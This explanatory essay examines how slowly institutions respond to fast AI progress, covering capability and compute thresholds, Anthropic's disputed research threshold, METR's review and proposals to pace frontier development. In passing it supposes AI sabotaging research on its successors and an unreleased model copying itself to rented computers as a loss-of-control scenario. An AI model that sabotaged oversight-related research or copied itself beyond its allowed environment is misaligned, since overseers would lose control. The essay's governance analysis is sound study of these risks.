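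The figure of 1,800 is for a law that takes as long as the AI Act but starts now, and it assumes that the pace of late 2026 continues for more than three years. The slower pace is a better guide to what happened while the EU was negotiating. At the faster pace, a horizon of one working week would grow to about 36 working years. Nobody could test that, and few real tasks are that long.

Laws also don't go out of date in proportion to the growth in time horizons. The AI Act bans governments and companies from scoring people on their social behaviour in certain harmful ways, and that ban makes as much sense for a powerful model as for a weak one. Rules that depend on a particular number or technique go out of date much faster. Because the horizon measures software work, 1,800-fold growth wouldn't mean 1,800 times as much danger.

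The calculation does show that a sudden jump in AI progress is worse for institutions that respond quickly, such as emergency teams, while a faster steady pace is worse for slower ones, such as most legislatures. Suppose that AI progress either jumps ahead by 0.9 doublings, which is six months of progress at the old pace, or speeds up from seven months per doubling to 3.6. The faster pace adds 5.2 doublings during a 39-month response, far more than the jump, but only 0.6 during a response of 4.1 months. The two are equally bad for an institution that takes a little over six months to respond, and most legislatures take longer than that.

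### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse (2025), presents the most ambitious version of the pacing problem. It argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because the number of researchers grows slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI does a large share of all research, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

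To show what this would be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

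The danger of faster technological progress comes from whatever doesn't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the problem to technology advancing at its usual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the usual pace, the 39 months it took to pass the AI Act would contain more than 32 years of ordinary technological change.

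Fixed schedules are one reason institutions respond slowly. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have been one reason for the delay. But the rule could account for only about half of it, and FDA staff also needed time to check the data.

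One might hope to leave the hardest decisions to a future AI that is both trustworthy and far more intelligent than people. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. But they argue that other problems will come before such an AI exists, and that some opportunities will close early:

- Early decisions set precedents that are hard to change, for example on the rights of digital beings or on who owns resources in space.
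- Some measures take a long time to work, such as reforming slow institutions.
- Rivals may agree to share power more easily while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

The weakest part of the argument is the forecast. The best evidence so far that AI speeds up research is METR's estimate that one company's progress roughly doubled, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect less acceleration in fields with slow or expensive experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is another reason for doubt. But the conclusion about institutions doesn't depend on a tenfold speed-up, because the hypothetical agency was already too late when the pace doubled.

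### Preparing in advance and using AI to respond

Institutions can prepare part of their response before a warning arrives, and AI can help with some of the rest. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies make if-then commitments to stricter access, independent review or suspension. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building AI tools now for forecasting, negotiation and advice, and removing bureaucratic obstacles to using them in government.

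The next table applies both ideas to the hypothetical agency. The assumptions are that AI makes noticing, assessing evidence and drafting four times as fast, and that a prepared agency has already adopted its measures, hired its staff and built its tests.

| Part | Neither | AI help | Preparation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Agreeing on the evidence | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
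| Drafting | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopting | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Building staff and tests | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforcing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total weeks | 22 | 14.5 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Total months | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

In the first section's example, governance time was 3.2 months after either a jump or a doubled pace, and 1.6 months after both. With AI help alone, the agency would miss even the longer deadline by a few days. Even if AI did its three parts instantly, the other three would still take 12 weeks. Preparation alone would be enough for a jump or a doubled pace but not for both, and only the last column fits within 1.6 months.

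The assumption about evidence is the most optimistic. AI can analyse test results quickly, but it can't make a company accept a finding that would delay its product. If agreement still took four weeks, the last column would total 6.5 weeks, or 1.5 months, which leaves almost no margin. Agencies and companies could save much of that time by agreeing beforehand on which test result would settle the matter.

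Government offices also adopt AI slowly. Xavier cites research that finds public bodies benefit from AI only after they change their routines, structure and culture. An agency that starts using AI only once a crisis has begun will probably get little help from it.

Officials who prepare in advance have to choose measures before they know much about the danger, a problem Collingridge would have recognised, and they may prepare for the wrong one. To address this, Xavier proposes reviewing the rules on a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow 1.8-fold between quarterly reviews and 3.2-fold between half-yearly ones. An urgent problem that came up just after a review could wait until the next, so an agency would need a way to call an extra one. Xavier's framework draws on existing research and hasn't been tested in practice.

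Some delays are useful. The FDA's notice period gives outside experts time to prepare, and public consultation can reveal mistakes officials missed. An agency that skipped such steps for every new AI model would make more errors and might lose public support. An agency could instead act first under an emergency power that expires after a few months, then consult the public before deciding whether to renew the measure.

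## Rules that take effect at a capability threshold

In the last section's example, an agency that had already adopted its measures and hired its staff needed eight weeks to respond instead of 22. AI companies and governments try to save time similarly by deciding beforehand what they will do once AI can do something dangerous. An if-then commitment names a capability, a test for it, and a safeguard to apply once the test detects it.

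A rule can take effect when a model reaches a set capability, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. For example, a rule might require a developer to offer a model only to vetted users if it breaks into a simulated company network in at least one of 20 attempts. The restriction would last until an outside reviewer approved the model's safeguards. However, a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 36% chance of failing all 20 and escaping the rule. Somebody also has to run the test and have the power to act on the result. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that states need to know who will act, and with what authority and staff, well before a model crosses a threshold.

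### What the companies have promised

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated policies in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. The table compares the thresholds that three of them set for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's wording dates from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Company | Threshold | What follows |
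|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI automates research | Stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and public risk reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until the company has set standards for safeguards |
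| Google DeepMind | AI use leads to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

A company whose progress had sped up 1.97 times would be just short of Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's "Critical" one. It might be over Google DeepMind's threshold, which doesn't include a number. *Capability-Based Planning* points out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

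Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Its research threshold is the most detailed, and a company can meet it in two ways. The company can have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or its pace of progress can double, compared both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such help. In the second case, automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

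The promised response is less definite. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that at the research threshold the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

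Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors can make such a case and it hasn't matched their safety measures. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

These conditions respond to a real problem, but they use up some of the time that a commitment is meant to save. When a company's model reaches the threshold, the company still has to find out what its rivals have built and how well they protect it before anyone knows which safeguard applies.

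### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on training compute instead of capability. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, so it gives earlier warning than any test of a finished model. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or sooner if it knows in advance. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training.

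A common approximation for the initial training is:

training compute = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1. It said this further training cost $294,000, against about $5.6 million for V3. If compute was proportional to cost, total compute rose by only about 5%. A model like R1 can therefore stay below a compute threshold even if all reinforcement learning counts toward it, because a small amount of that training brought a large gain in capability.

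Computation at answering time doesn't count towards the total at all, even though making many attempts and choosing the best greatly improved o1's results.

Better methods also make a fixed compute threshold less meaningful each year. Anthropic's policy uses an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, though larger initial training runs still help. Compute is therefore still useful for deciding which developers have to test their models and report the results, but it is a poor trigger for the safeguards themselves.

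### The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. METR reviewed the automated research part of the February 2026 report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The evidence included a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended better surveys and measures that would show acceleration earlier.

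The next report came out on 14 August and covered models as of 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version, which METR read, as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

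METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". But Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it by July.

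Within days of METR's review on 5 November, the company changed its position.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| 14 August | The speed-up is below a factor of two |
| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably doesn't meet it |
| 10 November | The company has met it, judging by future models and the overall rate of progress |

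The last two rows are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra had already concluded from METR's wider assessment of Anthropic that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

The company declared a crossing on 10 November, 118 days after 15 July, when one was plausible. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would have slightly more than doubled in that period. There is no sign that the delay caused harm, but if the hypothetical agency had been waiting for the declaration, the delay would have used up most of the five months it needs.

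Anthropic had done some of the work in advance. One safeguard for this threshold is an internal team that is better at getting around the company's defences than outside participants in its bounty programmes are. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal for biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. As for the rest of the work, Anthropic said in November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

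### How the time was lost

Part of the delay came from ambiguous wording. In February, the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These are very different, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments. Anthropic clarified the wording in April.

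Anthropic revised the wording again on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. Under the July wording, the threshold is met only if the overall trend accelerates. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI brings it back to the old pace, then AI has doubled the pace but the threshold isn't met. This is a defensible choice for a rule meant to catch runaway acceleration. But Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the rule has needed two clarifications in five months, so the argument it was meant to settle in advance is still open.

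Saturated tests were another cause. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, says the company kept its rating of "low" for automated research with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. The company therefore had to rely more on trends across many models. Zinner explains that such trends lag, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic admitted in its stock market filing of 2 November that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

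The estimates are also too rough for a threshold of exactly two. If the errors in METR's October estimate of 1.9 are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, its confidence interval implies about a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. A company that waits for its best estimate to reach two will often act late. It could instead promise to act once there is, say, a 20% chance that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by counting what it expects as well as what it observes.

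Finally, Anthropic was judging itself, since its chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. The policy requires a full outside review only if the report has significant redactions and the company has already concluded that a model is over the research threshold, so outsiders have no guaranteed say in that conclusion. Anthropic gave METR access anyway, which is how the public learned of the 1.97 figure. A trust that helps govern the company could also have requested a review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't.

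Self-assessment can also miss a safeguard that isn't working. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed in August a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to stop people using its models for chemical or biological weapons.

### How far below the danger the warning should be

A warning comes early enough only if the institution can finish its response before AI reaches the danger level:

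warning level ≤ danger level − (pace × response time + largest expected jump)

The hypothetical agency needs five months to respond. The next table shows how many index points of margin that requires. The last row adds the time between tests, because a model could cross the warning level the day after one test and nobody would know until the next.

| What the margin covers | Pace of 15 points a year | Pace of 30 points a year |
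|---|---|---|
| Response time only | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Response time and a 4-point jump | 10.25 | 16.5 |
| Response time, a 4-point jump and three months between tests | 14 | 24 |

If the agency prepared in advance and needed only eight weeks, the figures in the last row would fall to about 10 and 16 points. More frequent tests would also reduce them, but the agency can't reduce the share needed for a jump. Developers can't rule out jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument about misaligned AI.

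Large margins can trigger restrictions too early. If the agency set a margin of 24 points and progress then continued at 15 points a year without a jump, the warning would come 19 months before the danger. Companies would have to restrict harmless models for much of that time. This is easier to accept if the early safeguards, such as extra testing, are cheap and reversible, and the costly ones come later.

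Anthropic once had a margin of this kind. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. In the current policy's example of ordinary progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a sixfold buffer would last 9.8 months. At double that pace it would last 4.9 months, just short of what the hypothetical agency needs. The company tested its models after every fourfold increase, so in the worst case only a 1.5-fold margin would be left by the next test. That would last about two months at the ordinary pace and about one month at the faster pace.

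Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to predict exactly how large it should be. It now makes informal estimates of how further progress will affect its models. The exact number was fair to criticize, but uncertainty about the right buffer is a reason to make it larger.

### Proposals to slow the pace

Rules can also lengthen governance time by slowing AI development. Halving the pace doubles the time between a warning and the danger. In the first section's worst case, with a jump and a doubled pace, this would raise governance time from 1.6 months to 3.2, which is still too short for an agency that needs five months. Slowing down therefore works best with an earlier warning.

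In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested four ways in which the United States could begin by itself:

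- Pause all improvement of the most capable models, including unreleased ones, until better rules are ready.
- Require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish.
- Let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Cap the risk a company may create, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging whether it complies.

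They see the pause as a stopgap and the risk cap as the ideal, but one that would take longest to prepare.

The 70% and 25% in the second proposal would leave 5% of computing power for everything else. For a company that now spends half its computing power on training and research, that would be a tenfold cut. If labour and computing power are equally important, research effort would fall by about two thirds. But a tenfold increase in research labour would cancel the cut, and Cotra thinks AI has already multiplied labour at Anthropic by roughly that much. The limits might therefore have to become stricter as models improve, so Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the limits.

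The nine-month rule targets the feedback loop more directly. In December 2026, it would restrict researchers to models such as Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's pilot experiment, people with the newer Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6. The rule would also mean that AI could not sabotage the research that produces its successors until later.

The risk cap's example figure of 1% a month is less strict than it looks, because it adds up to about 11% over a year. Assessors would also struggle to tell 1% from 3%, since they have no track record to check either estimate against. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective, and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse the cap more easily than the simpler rules.

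In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the calls for slower development. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will publish policy proposals on the pace of development by January 15, 2027.

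### China, verification and cost

The most common objection is that China would catch up. President Trump has said he wants to keep American leadership in AI, and the Chinese government dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". TechRadar quotes John Strand, who runs a security company, comparing the situation to the nuclear arms race. He thinks limits adopted by one company or country won't hold until China, the United States and the leading developers negotiate together.

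Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. The next table shows how long an American lead would last if the US pace halved. It uses leads of three and seven months, about the range of recent estimates of how far behind the best open-weight models are. Most of those models are Chinese.

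| Chinese pace compared with before | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 28 months |
| Half | The lead remains | The lead remains |

If Chinese progress hardly depended on American models, the United States could slow down alone for only about six to 14 months before losing its lead. That might be long enough to prepare safeguards for one threshold, but not to slow down for a year or two and then return to competition, as Amodei wants. The reply is much stronger if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models. Either way, a longer slowdown would probably need an agreement with China.

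Compliance is also hard to verify, because a company can describe almost any research as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all code and results from their safety allocation, so a company that used the allocation to improve its models would also help its competitors. Auditors inside each company would test unreleased models and check how the company divides its computing power, which is easier than judging the purpose of each project. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can get extensive access, although Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Permanent auditors who report to a government could work faster and wouldn't need the company's permission to publish.

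Slower progress would also delay benefits, for instance in medicine, and cost companies money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, and interprets the filing to mean that the company's business will lose to rivals unless AI takes over AI research. A company in that position is unlikely to slow down alone, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic won't. A rule for the whole industry removes much of this problem, since no company loses ground to another. The rule on serving customers would also cost companies less than a pause, because they could keep earning money from the computing power they have bought. How much delay is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and people may disagree about that.

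Trump has rejected a slowdown, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require a slowdown today with little setup time, and that preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Preparing the auditors and tests now wouldn't oblige anyone to use them.

### Preparing without a forecast

All these rules require people to agree on where the threshold is and whether AI has crossed it. *Capability-Based Planning* warns that disagreement on either point can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. It proposes that governments instead work out what they would need to be able to do in a wide range of crises, and prepare to do it.

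Britain's pandemic planning shows the problem with preparing for the most likely threat. Influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't cover a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 does. For AI, planners might imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, they can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and whether that agency could legally order a cloud company to shut the computers down.

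The method has three steps:

1. Planners collect varied scenarios. They cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the harm on purpose, for each of four threats: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and concentration of power.
2. They judge whether each response, such as containing a model or coordinating with other countries, would help in each scenario, and whether the government could carry it out in time.
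3. They choose what to prepare, for example the responses that help in many scenarios without doing much damage, or those that matter most in the worst ones.

In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top of the responses under most selection methods. Containing a model already in use was needed less often but was more likely to decide the outcome. Most responses wouldn't have been available in time without preparation. Governments seemed better placed to respond to hacking and biological attacks, where they could use existing agencies, than to loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 responses in the pilot, so a single gap could make the whole effort fail.

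The research team itself rated only 13 of its 65 possible responses and gave each at most two ratings, so the rankings are illustrations and not a guide to spending. The approach also doesn't show when a government should act, so it doesn't replace thresholds. But it makes mistakes about thresholds less harmful, because an agency that already has its legal powers, staff and contacts can respond to a danger that arrives early or in a form nobody tested for.
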